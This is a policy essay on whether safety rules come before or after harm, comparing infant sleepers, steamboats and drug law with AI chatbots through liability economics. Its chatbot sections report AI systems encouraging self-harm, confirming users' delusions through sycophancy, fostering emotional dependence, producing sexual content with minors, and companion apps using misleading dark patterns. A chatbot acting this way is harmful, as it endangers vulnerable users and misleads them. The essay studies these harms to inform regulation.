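# Setting safety standards before or after harm: consumer industries and AI chatbots

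## What makes a safety rule reactive or anticipatory

A safety standard is a requirement on how a company designs, tests, labels or sells a product, meant to keep the product from hurting the people who use it. Governments write some standards into law, industry bodies publish voluntary ones, and companies adopt many other safeguards on their own. Cribs, cars and medicines now have many such rules, while AI chatbots, which the public took up in large numbers only after OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, have only a few recent ones.

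Reactive standard-setting means making a safety rule or safeguard only after a harm has occurred and become known. Anticipatory standard-setting means making one because people foresee a harm, before anyone has shown that it occurs in users. Few real rules are purely one or the other.

The inclined infant sleeper is a small bed that holds a baby at an angle of more than ten degrees. Sales of the models that companies later recalled reached nearly 6.5 million between May 2010 and August 2019, according to *Final Rule* (Vice and House, 2021), a draft by lawyers at the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC). ASTM International, a private body whose committees of producers, consumers, officials and academics write product specifications, began work on a standard for these sleepers in 2011 and published it in May 2015. According to CPSC's *Safety Standard for Infant Sleep Products* (2021),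 the agency had 657 incident reports in 2017, including 14 deaths. It judged that ASTM's standard dealt with the main hazards and proposed to make it compulsory almost unchanged. By October 2019, staff had received 451 more reports, including 59 deaths.

That same year, Fisher-Price recalled nearly 5 million Rock 'n Play sleepers after about 50 infant deaths, according to PIRG's *Waking up to the dangers of inclined infant sleepers*. The agency hired a biomechanics specialist to test the design, then proposed a much stricter rule that limited sleep surfaces to a ten-degree incline and required every product to meet the rules for bassinets. The commissioners approved it 3 to 1 in June 2021, and it took effect a year later. Congress went further and banned inclined sleepers from 12 November 2022 (CPSC, 2023).

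For inclined sleepers, the rule is about as reactive as a rule can be. But it also covers every other unregulated product marketed for the sleep of babies up to five months old, including "any future products developed for this age group". That includes baby boxes, which are cardboard boxes with a small mattress at the bottom. A company that sold them sued, and its strongest argument was that none of the agency's more than 150 incident reports involved a baby box. The D.C. Circuit upheld the rule in *Finnbin, LLC v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2022). It reasoned that other products had tipped over when parents put them on sofas, that anything with a flat bottom can be put on a sofa, and that a firm stand would reduce the risk. The lack of incident reports was weak evidence that baby boxes were safe, since fewer than one in a hundred American households with a newborn buys one.

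So a single rule reacted to deaths from one product and anticipated deaths from another. It could cover the second product because a known mechanism, tipping, plainly applied to both. When the mechanism is less certain, extending a rule this way is harder to defend, and the law may not allow it. The baby-box rule rested on a special statute for infant products. Under its general powers, the CPSC must first carry out a rigorous cost-benefit analysis, and courts have faulted it for imprecise injury data. An agency can hardly produce precise injury data before anyone is injured, so this requirement tends to make ordinary product rules reactive, even if the regulator would prefer to act earlier.

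### The tools and when they act

Whether a safety rule is reactive or anticipatory depends on both when it was created and when it applies to a particular product. The infant sleep rule came after dozens of deaths, but it now stops sleepers that don't meet it before any reach shops.

Premarket review acts earliest. A regulator, or someone following a regulator's rules, must assess a product's safety before a company may sell it. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews drugs and high-risk medical devices this way. In *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Sharkey (2024) points out that even this review leaves much unknown, because a far larger and more varied population uses a drug after approval than during trials. Drug makers must therefore still watch for new hazards and revise their labels.

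A mandatory product standard also applies before a product causes harm. It sets requirements for performance, warnings or instructions, and an accredited outside laboratory must test infant products against them before sale. Each new model has to pass the stated tests, but no official decides whether it is safe overall, and the tests are only as good as the list of hazards they are based on. CPSC commissioner Kaye (2021) noted in *Statement on the Passage of the Safety Standard for Infant Sleep Products* that many infant sleep products had faced no requirements before the standard passed, contrary to what parents assumed.

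A voluntary standard is a safety specification that an industry or standards body writes and that companies are not legally required to follow. It too can shape a product before sale if the company adopts it. In practice, voluntary standards also often follow injuries, since CPSC staff give ASTM's committees anonymized incident data to work from. They can also prevent mandatory rules, because under its general powers the CPSC cannot issue one where a voluntary standard adequately reduces the risk and most companies are likely to comply.

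Recalls happen after a product is on sale and usually after someone has been hurt. They protect the remaining owners only imperfectly. Vice and House observed that sleepers physically similar to recalled ones were still available from small companies and on the second-hand market.

Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm that one's product has caused. Courts decide on it after the harm, but its defenders value it mostly because it encourages precautions beforehand. The economist Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, uses the example of a restaurant that can install sprinklers for $2,000. The sprinklers cut the long-term risk of a fire from 4% to 1%, and a fire does $100,000 of harm. Under a negligence rule, an owner pays only if he failed to take a required precaution. Going without sprinklers would therefore mean expected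 damages of 4% × $100,000, or $4,000, so the owner installs them before any court is involved. Enforcement also costs less than inspecting every restaurant. If a check costs $500, inspections cost $500 per restaurant, while a court checks only after a fire. With sprinklers installed, the expected cost of that check is 1% × $500, or $5.

The argument holds only if the owner can afford the damages and the victim can show what caused the harm. Shavell argues for keeping regulation alongside liability because either condition can fail. The difficulty of proving what caused the harm will matter a good deal for chatbots.

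A company's own safety programs can come before or after harm. A company may carry out a pre-release risk assessment, a documented examination of likely harms before a launch or major change, or it may add a safeguard such as a parental control the week after a scandal. It may also run an industry-funded program, in which it pays for education, research or harm-reduction work on the harm its own product causes. The company chooses when to act, and it can stop unless a law or contract binds it.

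### Chatbots and the harms at issue

A chatbot answers its user in ordinary language. Today's chatbots run on large language models, statistical systems that have learned from vast amounts of text to predict likely wording. Developers cannot predict exactly how their chatbots will answer. General-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, handle a wide range of tasks. Companion chatbots give human-like replies and can sustain a social relationship with a user over many conversations. Replika, Character.AI and Nomi offer that relationship as the product.

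Sources disagree about which chatbots count as companions. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study by the Virginia legislature's technology commission, JCOTS, defines them as only those systems that companies design and market for emotional support. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) includes any AI system that provides companionship, whatever its designer intended. The definition determines how much a rule covers. JCOTS cites research by the UK's AI Security Institute in which only 5% of people who used AI for emotional support turned to a chatbot marketed for companionship, and a British survey in which teenagers' favourite "companion" was ChatGPT.

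JCOTS concludes from this that the distinction between companion and general-purpose chatbots is not meaningful for policy. That seems too strong. JCOTS also cites a test in which researchers simulated adolescents in a health crisis. General-purpose chatbots responded appropriately more than 80% of the time, compared with 22.2% for companion chatbots. A law that covered only companion products would miss most of the use, but those products may still be more dangerous for the people who use them.

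Chatbot use is very common. OpenAI says ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, over 100 million of them paying, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by DoNews in December 2026 in *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. In February it had 900 million weekly users. A 2026 Pew Research Center survey, cited by JCOTS, found that about half of American adults use chatbots and 14% of adults use them for companionship or emotional support. It also found that 25% of adults use them almost daily, which is roughly half of all chatbot users.

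The latest Pew figures for teenagers in the same study are from 2025, when 64% used chatbots and 9% used Character.AI. Common Sense Media, a children's media charity, found that 72% of teenagers had tried an AI companion. The figures probably differ mainly because the surveys counted different things as companions.

Five harms to ordinary users recur in the research and the complaints. The most serious is self-harm, when a chatbot encourages a person in crisis to hurt themselves or fails to discourage them. Some families have sued over suicides. JCOTS describes a 2026 analysis of more than 390,000 messages from 19 people who said long chatbot use had severely harmed them. When these users disclosed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm in 56.4% of cases and facilitated or encouraged it in almost 10%. The researchers chose people who already reported harm, so these percentages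 don't show how often chatbots respond this way to users in general.

Reinforced delusions are a second harm. Chatbots tend to agree with their users at the expense of accuracy, a trait researchers call sycophancy and trace partly to training on human approval. A chatbot can therefore confirm a user's false and frightening belief for hours. The same agreeableness can make users emotionally dependent. Some withdraw from other people, or grieve when an update changes the chatbot's manner. Both large companies' chatbots and obscure apps have produced sexual content with minors. Knox and colleagues cite Meta's internal rules, which explicitly allowed "romantic or sensual" chatbot interactions with children. Dangerous medical advice is another harm. Sharkey mentions a person who was hospitalized after an AI system misidentified a poisonous mushroom, and in a survey by the American Psychological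 Association, 39% of psychologists had patients who had used AI to diagnose themselves.

Nobody knows how often these harms occur. JCOTS found a growing number of correlations between chatbot design and emotional harm, but little evidence of a general causal link across the population. The New York Times documented over 50 cases of psychological crisis within a year, but a newspaper's tally can't establish a rate. The CPSC had hundreds of incident reports on sleepers when it began to write its rule, while there is no comparable stream of reports on chatbots.

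### Why chatbots fit existing categories badly

Most of the tools above apply to a legal category of product, and the category often depends on what the seller says the product is for. Vice and House explain that the FDA may regulate a wedge pillow as a medical device if its maker markets it for acid reflux, and that a baby lounger counts as a sleep product if the packaging shows a sleeping infant. This approach works tolerably well for pillows and loungers but badly for a chatbot that people buy to draft emails and then confide in.

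Eom, Renner and Chinn (2026), in *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality*, describe three ways companion platforms fall between regulatory categories. They affect mental health but are not medical devices, and they often pass as "general wellness apps", a label that presumes low risk and brings minimal oversight. They foster dependence much as social media does, but regulators do not treat them as social media. Even that category would bring little federal protection in the United States, where Congress has passed no law specifically on social media and states began passing such laws only within the last three years. Companies also sell companion platforms by subscription, as a continuing service, which fits poorly with rules for goods.

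The last mismatch affects liability because American courts apply strict liability, which can make a seller pay even when it took all reasonable care, to defective products and not to services. Courts have long had trouble classifying information. In one case that Sharkey recounts, readers fell severely ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, and a federal appeals court dismissed their product claim because the contents were "pure thought and expression". Other courts had treated aeronautical charts as products. Judges have split in much the same way over social media. A California state court held that a platform is not a product because each user experiences it differently, while a federal court in the same state considered features such as endless feeds individually and allowed product claims over some of them.

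Sharkey proposes replacing the legal test of whether a thing is tangible with one of whether a company mass-produces it and exposes many people to the same risk. ChatGPT would easily count as a product because everyone starts from the same underlying system, whereas a model that a developer has tuned to one law firm's files looks more like a service. The proposal has the merit of following the original reason for strict liability, which was that mass production exposed thousands of strangers to one maker's mistakes.

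Even with a new label, a review before launch may soon be out of date, because a company can alter a chatbot overnight for everyone who uses it, whereas a crib stays as it was when the laboratory tested it. Withdrawing a chatbot or one of its features is also difficult, because users may have grown attached to it. Eom and colleagues report that such users felt grief and distress when Replika removed erotic role-play in 2023 and when OpenAI retired its GPT-4o model. By the end of July 2026, sixteen American states had passed their own chatbot laws, and each has to decide what counts as the product before it can say when that product is safe enough to release.

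## Three views on when safety rules should be set

Writers on chatbot safety disagree about when rules should be set as much as about what they should require. Some would let companies release products, watch for harm, and then write rules to address it. Others would make companies look for harm before release. A third group would leave most of the work to the companies, which know their products and can change them quickly. All three positions are older than chatbots, and few people hold any of them in a pure form.

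### Learn from harm

Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist at Berkeley, defended reactive standard-setting in his book *Searching for Safety* (1988). He had worked out the core of the argument nine years earlier, in a letter written days after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. In *Trial Without Error*, Wildavsky (1979) attacked the demand that nobody try a technology until someone can guarantee that nothing will go wrong, a test he thought the steam engine would never have passed. He argued that people learn about danger mostly from mistakes. First models are rarely reliable, and experience removes their faults. A society that allows fewer trials has fewer mistakes to learn from, so more errors stay uncorrected.

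Wildavsky also objected to the cost of precaution. There are endlessly more possible harms than actual ones, so anyone who tries to guard against them all must rule out one hypothetical after another. Only large organizations can afford to do this, so small competitors drop out, innovation slows, and society comes to depend on a few designs. If one of those designs then fails in a way nobody foresaw, the damage is widespread, and society has already spent the resources it needs to respond. Wildavsky's boldest claim is that too much precaution can therefore make a catastrophe more likely.

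His alternative was resilience, the capacity to overcome difficulties after they occur. In an essay on risk for Econlib, an economics website, he and Adam Wildavsky explained why they thought resilience was easier to achieve than anticipation. To prevent a harm, people must know what it will be, how probable it is and which remedy works without making things worse. Recovery requires much less foresight but a larger stock of general resources, such as wealth, knowledge and organization, which people can use on problems they did not predict.

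Wildavsky accepted some prevention. Even in 1979 he called the choice a matter of balance, and he would have guarded in advance against the most likely or most dangerous harms. Katzman (1988), in a review of *Searching for Safety*, argued that anticipation works well for a familiar technology whose failures are not catastrophic, while for an unfamiliar one a general capacity to respond may be a better use of resources. Katzman also found it odd that Wildavsky was highly critical of the American tort system, under which injured people sue, because lawsuits help a society recover from accidents by spreading the victims' losses. Someone who distrusts both advance rules and lawsuits still has to explain how the company, as well as its injured customer, will learn from the error.

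According to The Regulatory Review's *Bridging the AI Regulatory Gap Through Product Liability*, Sharkey, the law professor who would classify mass-market chatbots as products, thinks premarket rules for a new technology are hard to write because nobody yet knows the risks. She thinks lawsuits force information about those risks into the open. Regulators can watch how various standards work before adopting a formal rule. The FDA has moved in this direction with AI medical devices, relying less on approval before sale and more on monitoring afterwards, because its older approach would require a new submission for every change to a device that keeps learning.

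The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, applies a similar argument to chatbots and children. ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) counted nearly 100 state chatbot bills as of August 2026. Its author, Alex Ambrose, thinks legislators are rushing and are copying social media rules that did not work. She wants them to target documented harms and fund research on other possible harms. She rejects the comparison with tobacco because every cigarette contains the same dangerous compounds while chatbots differ from one another, and because research has not found that chatbots damage health on a similar scale.

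Ambrose argues that hasty rules can also hurt people. Some teenagers confide in chatbots when no trusted adult is available, and a ban would cut them off. She cites a Stanford study in which one in eight adolescents used chatbots for mental-health advice. She also expects companies facing a vague legal duty to prevent "harm" would block useful conversations about suicide, eating disorders and sexuality to avoid lawsuits.

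ITIF still supports some firm rules. It favours laws like California's that make companies refer suicidal users to crisis services, because families have documented deaths. More surprisingly, it praises a Utah law that sets a quite demanding standard in advance for mental-health chatbots. Licensed therapists must take part in developing them, and the company must ensure through testing that the chatbot poses no greater risk than therapy with a licensed human. ITIF's position is close to Wildavsky's own balance of setting rules in advance for dangers that professionals already understand and being patient about others.

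This view's weak point is that it relies on people noticing the error. Wildavsky expected a more dangerous technology to lose out to its competitors. But ITIF itself cites a study in *Science* in which users preferred sycophantic AI models even when the models gave bad advice. ITIF argues that sycophancy should be left alone because users like it. The study is better evidence that competition will not correct the problem, because people who enjoy the trait that is misleading them have little reason to complain or switch products.

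### Act before release

Supporters of early action often appeal to the precautionary principle. San Francisco adopted a version in 2003, under which the city may not treat a lack of full scientific certainty as sufficient reason to postpone protection where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. The Wildavskys quote this text to attack it. They argue that its supporters assume, when they should prove, that the protective measure does not itself damage health. This is a good objection to a ban on companion chatbots, which might take away real support. It has less force against a safeguard such as a crisis referral, where any damage to health is hard to see.

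The sociologist David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can still control a technology early in its life but do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. He wrote that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty* quotes this passage but disputes that this is a true dilemma. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, attributes the later loss of control to the groups that form around a technology and have an interest in its continuing.

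The second half of the dilemma still applies to chatbots for social reasons, even though they are technically easy to alter. A regulator who ordered a change would face the same distress from users that Replika and OpenAI did, and a company with paying subscribers has its own reasons to resist. Users grow more attached with every month of use, so a rule about how a companion may behave is easier to impose before people have built relationships around the behaviour.

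People who want early rules usually stress how hard it is to control a technology later, but Collingridge's point about early ignorance supports Wildavsky just as well. Collingridge himself argued for corrigibility, which means preferring choices that are easy to reverse if they prove wrong. A company could follow that advice by releasing a new companion feature to a small group for a limited time before offering it to millions. This approach falls between waiting for harm and trying to predict it.

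The most common proposal for protecting children is a statutory duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. Nonnecke (2026), who directs policy at the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues for one in *Why Congress Must Codify a Chatbot Duty of Care*. She writes that nearly 30% of American teenagers use chatbots daily and one in five seek mental-health advice from them. Parents have sued, but courts provide remedies only after harm. She argues that some of the danger is already foreseeable, because researchers have linked it to design choices such as human-like personas, simulated emotional relationships and features that maximize time spent. She points out that Congress did not rely on lawsuits and voluntary promises to make cars and toys safe.

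Some critics fear that safety rules would hurt innovation. Nonnecke replies that the American car industry still contributes $1.2 trillion a year to the economy, and the toy industry $155 billion. Those figures show that safety rules did not destroy either industry, but not which useful products the rules delayed or prevented. She also says the law would require small companies to do only what is reasonable for their size. This would reduce the burden on startups, but a teenager using a startup's companion app might then have less protection than one using ChatGPT.

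Another argument, from economics, is that advance rules can encourage innovation. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, start from the fact that courts make mistakes. A company that cannot predict whether a court will punish it may stay out of a market where it would have done good. If a regulator examines the risk and sets a standard beforehand, the company gains some certainty, provided that compliance reduces or rules out later penalties. A duty of care gives less certainty than a specific standard, because a court still decides afterwards what was reasonable.

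A duty of care also differs from premarket review because it doesn't require anyone to approve the product. Some legislators want to move closer to premarket review. In July 2026, Representatives Valerie Foushee and Greg Casar announced a federal bill that would require chatbot safety assessments. These assessments are useful only if examiners can find problems before users are hurt.

Before a companion app launches, inspectors could check it for dark patterns, interface designs that benefit the company at the user's expense. Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Games with My Heart*, looked for them in the five most popular apps that fitted their criteria: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. A researcher followed a script through sign-up, free use and paid use, then left each app alone for 4 hours and for 25 hours to see what notifications it sent. Colleagues searched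 the recordings and found many dark patterns in all five apps, including 87 cases in which an app gave misleading information or hid or delayed something the user needed to know. But the researchers counted design features, not injuries, so a regulator would still have to judge which features are dangerous enough to forbid.

### Let industry lead

The main case for letting industry lead is that companies have more knowledge and can act faster. A company that makes a chatbot can study its design and run tests that outsiders cannot, and it can correct a fault for every user at once. A legislature may need a year to pass a rule, and the product may change several times before it does.

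Shavell's *Liability for accidents* (2008), a survey of the economic theory, explains that customers who understood products' risks perfectly would pay less for risky ones, which would give sellers the right incentive to make them safe without any regulator or court. Voluntary standards can support this incentive by helping buyers identify products that meet a shared specification. ITIF wants the AI industry to write such standards, covering for example disclosures about emotional dependency and what a chatbot should do when a user talks of self-harm. It considers Meta's decision to bar teenagers from its AI characters unless a parent approves, and OpenAI's system for predicting a user's age, to be a start.

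OpenAI's *Advancing youth safety and opportunity through global leadership*, published ahead of the G7 summit in June 2026, lists nine principles. Under these, companies should build in safeguards by default and not leave protection mainly to parents. They should estimate users' ages, and apply the protective settings when they cannot tell. Each year they should assess the risks and benefits of their products for young people and deal with the risks "before harm occurs". OpenAI's *Advancing youth safety in EMEA* cites measures the company has already taken, including parental controls, age prediction and principles for how its models treat users under 18.

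An annual assessment is weaker than a pre-release risk assessment because a company could launch a new voice or memory feature in March and not examine it until December. OpenAI also wants the assessments to draw on evidence from actual use, which a company gets only after release. However, it supports independent audits to common standards, laws that let governments check and enforce the safeguards, and an international institute for youth AI safety. Outsiders would then check the companies' own assessments.

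ITIF is more sceptical of government than OpenAI on two points. It opposes age checks for all users, while OpenAI would require companies to distinguish minors from adults. It also opposes bans on targeted advertising, while OpenAI would prohibit such advertising to young people when it invades their privacy. OpenAI's willingness to accept regulation may be sincere, but an age-assurance rule also costs less for a company that has already built an age-prediction system than for a small rival without one.

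A single company can act quickly, but an industry lacks that advantage. ASTM's committee spent four years on its inclined-sleeper standard. The argument that relies on what customers know is also doubtful for chatbots, since a parent comparing two of them can hardly find out which one responds better to a suicidal teenager. Nonnecke gives the example of car makers, who competed on safety once a federal agency published five-star ratings. They did so because someone outside the industry had measured the difference.

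Knowing about a danger also does not give a company a reason to spend money on reducing it. How much it spends depends partly on what the harm will cost the company itself.

### Shavell's model of liability and regulation

Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, compared two ways of making companies take care. Let *x* be what a company spends on precautions, *p(x)* the probability of an accident at that level of spending, and *h* the harm an accident does. More spending lowers the probability, but by less and less. Society does best when the total of precautions and expected harm is as small as possible:

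*x + p(x)h*

In practice this means spending on safety until one more dollar would prevent only one more dollar of expected harm.

A company that faces only liability does a different sum. It pays nothing if nobody sues, and it can never pay more than it owns. If *q* is the chance that a victim sues and *y* is the company's assets, it minimizes:

*x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)*

The last term is the harm or the company's assets, whichever is smaller. If victims always sue and the company can always pay, the company's sum is the same as society's, and the company takes the right amount of care. Otherwise it takes too little.

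An example with invented numbers shows the size of the effect. Suppose a companion chatbot might fail users in crisis and cause $100 million of harm. The company has enough money to pay for that harm, and it can choose among four levels of spending on safeguards. All costs are in millions of dollars.

| Spending on safeguards | Chance of the harm | Total cost to society | Company's expected cost if victims sue 40% of the time | Company's expected cost if victims sue 10% of the time |
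|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20 | 8 | **2** |
| 2 | 10% | 12 | **6** | 3 |
| 5 | 4% | **9** | 6.6 | 5.4 |
| 9 | 2% | 11 | 9.8 | 9.2 |

The expected cost to society is lowest when the company spends $5 million on safeguards, for a total of $9 million ($5 million plus 4% of $100 million). If victims always sued, the company would face the same total and choose the same spending. If they sue 40% of the time, the company minimizes its own expected cost by spending $2 million. If they sue only 10% of the time, even a well-informed company with no malice would spend nothing, and the expected cost to society would rise to $20 million.

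In principle, a court could correct this by raising damages. Shavell's rule is to divide the harm by the chance of being held liable. If that chance is 10%, a court would award $1 billion for $100 million of harm, and the company's expected payment would again equal the harm. But this works only if the company can pay $1 billion. A company with $40 million can lose no more than that, however large the award, and with a 10% chance of suit it will still spend nothing.

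A regulator could simply order the company to spend $5 million, whatever its assets and however rarely victims sue. But the regulator in Shavell's model knows only the average harm across companies, not the harm each one might do, so it must set one standard for all. Suppose a shop's customer-service chatbot has the same accident probabilities but could do only $10 million of harm. The shop's total cost is lowest, at $2 million, when it spends nothing. The $5 million rule would raise that total to $5.4 million. ITIF has the same worry about laws that treat retail chatbots and companion chatbots alike.

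Shavell's working-paper version, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), includes a larger example in which the possible harm is evenly distributed between $10,000 and $100,000. Liability alone did better than regulation alone when the parties had $80,000 in assets and a 90% chance of being sued, and also when they had $70,000 and a 65% chance. Regulation did better at $60,000 and 50%. So liability can do better than a uniform rule even when parties often escape suit and cannot pay for the largest harms.

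Combining regulation with the threat of lawsuits was best in the first two cases. The ideal required spending was $70 or $76, compared with $86.12 under regulation alone, because the threat of lawsuits led the more dangerous parties to do more than the minimum. In the third case, the threat was too weak to add anything.

### Four tests, applied to chatbots

In a companion paper, *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), Shavell reduced the choice to four questions: who knows more about the risk, whether the company can pay, whether victims will sue, and what each system costs to run.

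Companies and outside experts know different things about chatbot risks. A company knows its chatbot's design and can study conversations, which favours liability, since it leaves the choice of precautions to the company. Chatbots also vary widely, so one rule will fit many of them badly. But a company may know little about what happens to a user after the conversation ends, and a small developer may know little about suicide or psychosis. Shavell accepts that some risks need medical or epidemiological expertise, which a public authority may be better placed to supply. Clinicians know a good deal about how to respond to a suicidal person, but nobody yet knows much about the effects of several years with an artificial partner. So a rule on crisis responses is easier to defend than a rule on users' attachment to chatbots.

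OpenAI and Google could pay large damage awards, but many of the newer companion app developers probably have few assets. Rauh and colleagues cite a count of 16 active companion apps in 2022, 86 in 2024 and 337 by July 2025. A developer that can close one app and open another also has little to fear from a judgment. Shavell lists minimum asset requirements and safety regulation among the remedies for companies that cannot pay.

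The chance of a lawsuit varies with the type of harm. A suicide is a definite event, and a family may find a written record of the conversations before it. But the family has to show that the chatbot contributed, and courts are still working out how product law applies to chatbots. Emotional dependence is much harder to sue over because it develops slowly, it has other possible causes, and the harm to each user may be less than a lawyer would charge. Shavell shows that when a harm is smaller than the cost of suing, no victim will sue, so the company has no reason to take a precaution even if it would prevent the harm for one hundredth of the harm's cost. In the terms of the worked example, *q* may be fairly high for deaths and close to zero for loneliness.

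Liability costs less to run than regulation here, as in Shavell's restaurant example. A regulator who reviewed every companion app would have to examine hundreds, and re-examine each one whenever it changed substantially. But lawsuits are expensive when they do happen. Shavell reports estimates that the legal system spends a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim. The cost of regulatory review is a reason not to require full premarket review of each update, but it is a weaker reason to oppose a short list of compulsory safeguards that an inspector could check by using the app.

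Together, the tests favour some regulation alongside liability, with the rules concentrated on companion apps from small companies and on harms that rarely lead to lawsuits. The law could rely more on liability for deaths linked to the largest companies' chatbots. This judgment rests on theory, since nobody has measured *q* or *p(x)* for any chatbot. Shavell's model also assumes that a company knows how much each precaution will reduce the risk. Wildavsky and Collingridge both worried about the period when nobody knows this, and the model cannot be used to determine how long that period lasts or how best to end it.

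### The facts in dispute

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how much freedom to give a teenager, but much of it depends on four questions of fact.

**Do safety rules ever come before disasters?** If governments have almost never acted until people died, anyone who proposes setting rules for chatbots before harm occurs must explain why governments would act earlier this time. The baby-box rule is one modest precedent, but regulators based it on deaths from similar products. Clearer examples would show that early action is politically possible, but not that it was wise.

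**Whom do delay and haste harm?** Setting a rule too late hurts people who use a dangerous product between the first warning and the rule, while setting one too hastily hurts people whom a useful product would have helped if it had arrived sooner. Investigators can often name the victims of delay, but victims of haste rarely know they are victims, so counting only known cases understates the harm from haste. A fair comparison has to estimate both groups for the same product.

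**Do industry's own programs reduce harm?** The case for letting companies lead depends on evidence that their programs result in fewer injuries than there would have been otherwise. Showing that companies spend money, publish principles or run courses is not enough. OpenAI's proposals deserve more trust if programs in older industries reduced injuries. But if companies mainly used those programs to delay rules that would have worked, legislators should not accept them as a substitute.

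**Can anyone find chatbot harms before release?** One method is the simulated-user test, in which researchers or another AI model play a user with set characteristics and score the chatbot's replies. If such tests reveal the failures that later hurt people, Wildavsky was too pessimistic about anticipating harm, at least for those failures. But some harms may appear only after months of conversation with a particular kind of person. A premarket review would miss these and might falsely reassure parents, so companies and regulators would have to look for them among people already using the product.

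## How disasters produced safety rules in older consumer industries

Several of the best-known American safety laws followed disasters, and many people believe that it takes a disaster to produce a safety rule. It is less clear whether those laws would have passed anyway, or whether a disaster is usually enough to produce a law. Answering these questions requires looking at what people knew before each incident, whether anyone had already drafted a rule, and what the incident changed.

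### Steamboats

Steamboats were the first product that the US government regulated for safety. Their boilers sometimes burst, and by 1838 explosions had killed more than two thousand Americans, according to *Exploding Steamboats, Senate Debates, and Technical Reports*, a history of the first federal law. Philadelphia's city councils had investigated boiler explosions in 1817. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* reports that the city sent its panel's recommendations to the state legislature, which ignored them. Alabama required inspections in 1826 and several other states followed, but these laws had almost no effect because a state could regulate only travel within its borders.

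Congress also had proposals before it acted. A congressional document mentions years of petitions and a bill that a House committee reported in 1832. Congress heard calls for action in two State of the Union addresses, and the government paid the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, to find out why boilers burst. On 25 April 1838, all four boilers of the *Moselle*, which held the speed record to St. Louis, exploded at once as the boat left Cincinnati. About 150 of its 260 to 280 passengers died or went missing. The Steamboat Act became law 73 days later.

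*Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, a note in the Washington University Law Review, describes how vague the Act was. Inspectors had to make sure that hulls were sound and boilers safe, but the Act defined neither term. Boats had to carry "suitable" lifeboats. Owners had to obtain a certificate from an inspector appointed by the local federal judge. Judges knew little about boilers, and many of the people who did were disqualified because they had money in boatbuilding. The note attributes the vagueness partly to haste and partly to legislators' ignorance. Haste is a poor explanation for a law that Congress had been considering for six years, and the Franklin Institute had already supplied the expertise.

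The *Henry Clay*, a Hudson River boat, caught fire on 28 July 1852 after racing a rival. It carried about 500 passengers and two lifeboats, and at least seventy people died. A court later acquitted its surviving officers of manslaughter, an offence that included carrying passengers without a licence. The law review note infers from the acquittal that the boat had a licence, and so that an inspector had considered two lifeboats suitable for 500 people.

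Congress passed a much more detailed Act 33 days after the fire. It listed permitted boiler materials and required a hydrostatic test, in which an inspector fills the boiler with water under pressure to see whether it holds. Pilots and engineers needed licences, and each boat had to carry a set number of lifeboats. The Act also required inspectors to refuse papers to any boat without safe provisions against fire. But local officials still carried out the inspections.

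On 27 April 1865, a boiler exploded on the steamboat *Sultana* near Memphis. The boat was carrying more than 2,400 people, mostly Union soldiers just released from Confederate prison camps, and more than 1,700 died. The crew had pressed a reluctant boilermaker to patch a boiler that needed a larger repair. The 1852 Act already forbade running a boat in that condition, so stricter specifications would not have helped much. In 1871, Congress created a national Steamboat Inspection Service, set uniform qualifications for its inspectors, and let them limit the number of passengers.

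The deadliest of the three disasters had the slowest response. Congress acted 33 days after the *Henry Clay* fire killed about seventy people, but took almost six years to act after the *Sultana* disaster killed 1,700. The *Henry Clay* burned just outside New York, and many of its victims were wealthy and prominent. The *Sultana*'s soldiers died on the Mississippi less than two weeks after Lincoln's assassination, when newspapers had a lot of other news to cover.

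The date of a first law can also be misleading. National, uniform inspection came 33 years after the 1838 Act, but some historians think effective regulation began sooner. Jerry Mashaw, a legal scholar, finds a working agency in the 1850s, with permanent inspectors who could issue licences and write rules, though *Not Originally Intended*, a review of his book in the Claremont Review of Books, calls that account doubtful. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, a statistical study, found that the 1852 law reduced explosions at first, while the 1838 law did not. On that evidence, passengers waited 14 years for a law that worked. The 1838 Act failed because it required safety without defining it or saying who was competent to check it. A general duty of care for chatbots could fail for the same reason if no expert body fills in the details.

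### Elixir Sulfanilamide

Premarket review of drugs in the United States dates from the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938. Its predecessor, a 1906 law, let officials act against adulterated or mislabelled drugs but did not require anyone to test a drug before selling it. By 1933 the FDA's staff knew the law's gaps well. They drafted a replacement with help from outside lawyers, and Senator Royal Copeland introduced it that June. The agency also assembled an exhibit of harmful and useless products, which a reporter named the "American Chamber of Horrors". The Food and Drug Law Institute's *Commemorating the 80th anniversary* (2018) credits a book based on the exhibit with winning the support of many women's groups.

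David Cavers, a law professor, was one of the drafters. In *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*, he describes a five-year campaign that hardly anyone outside the affected industries noticed. The food, drug and cosmetic industries had members in every congressional district, and newspapers depended on their advertising. As far as he could find, the New York Times put the bill on its front page only once, to report a disturbance in the Senate galleries.

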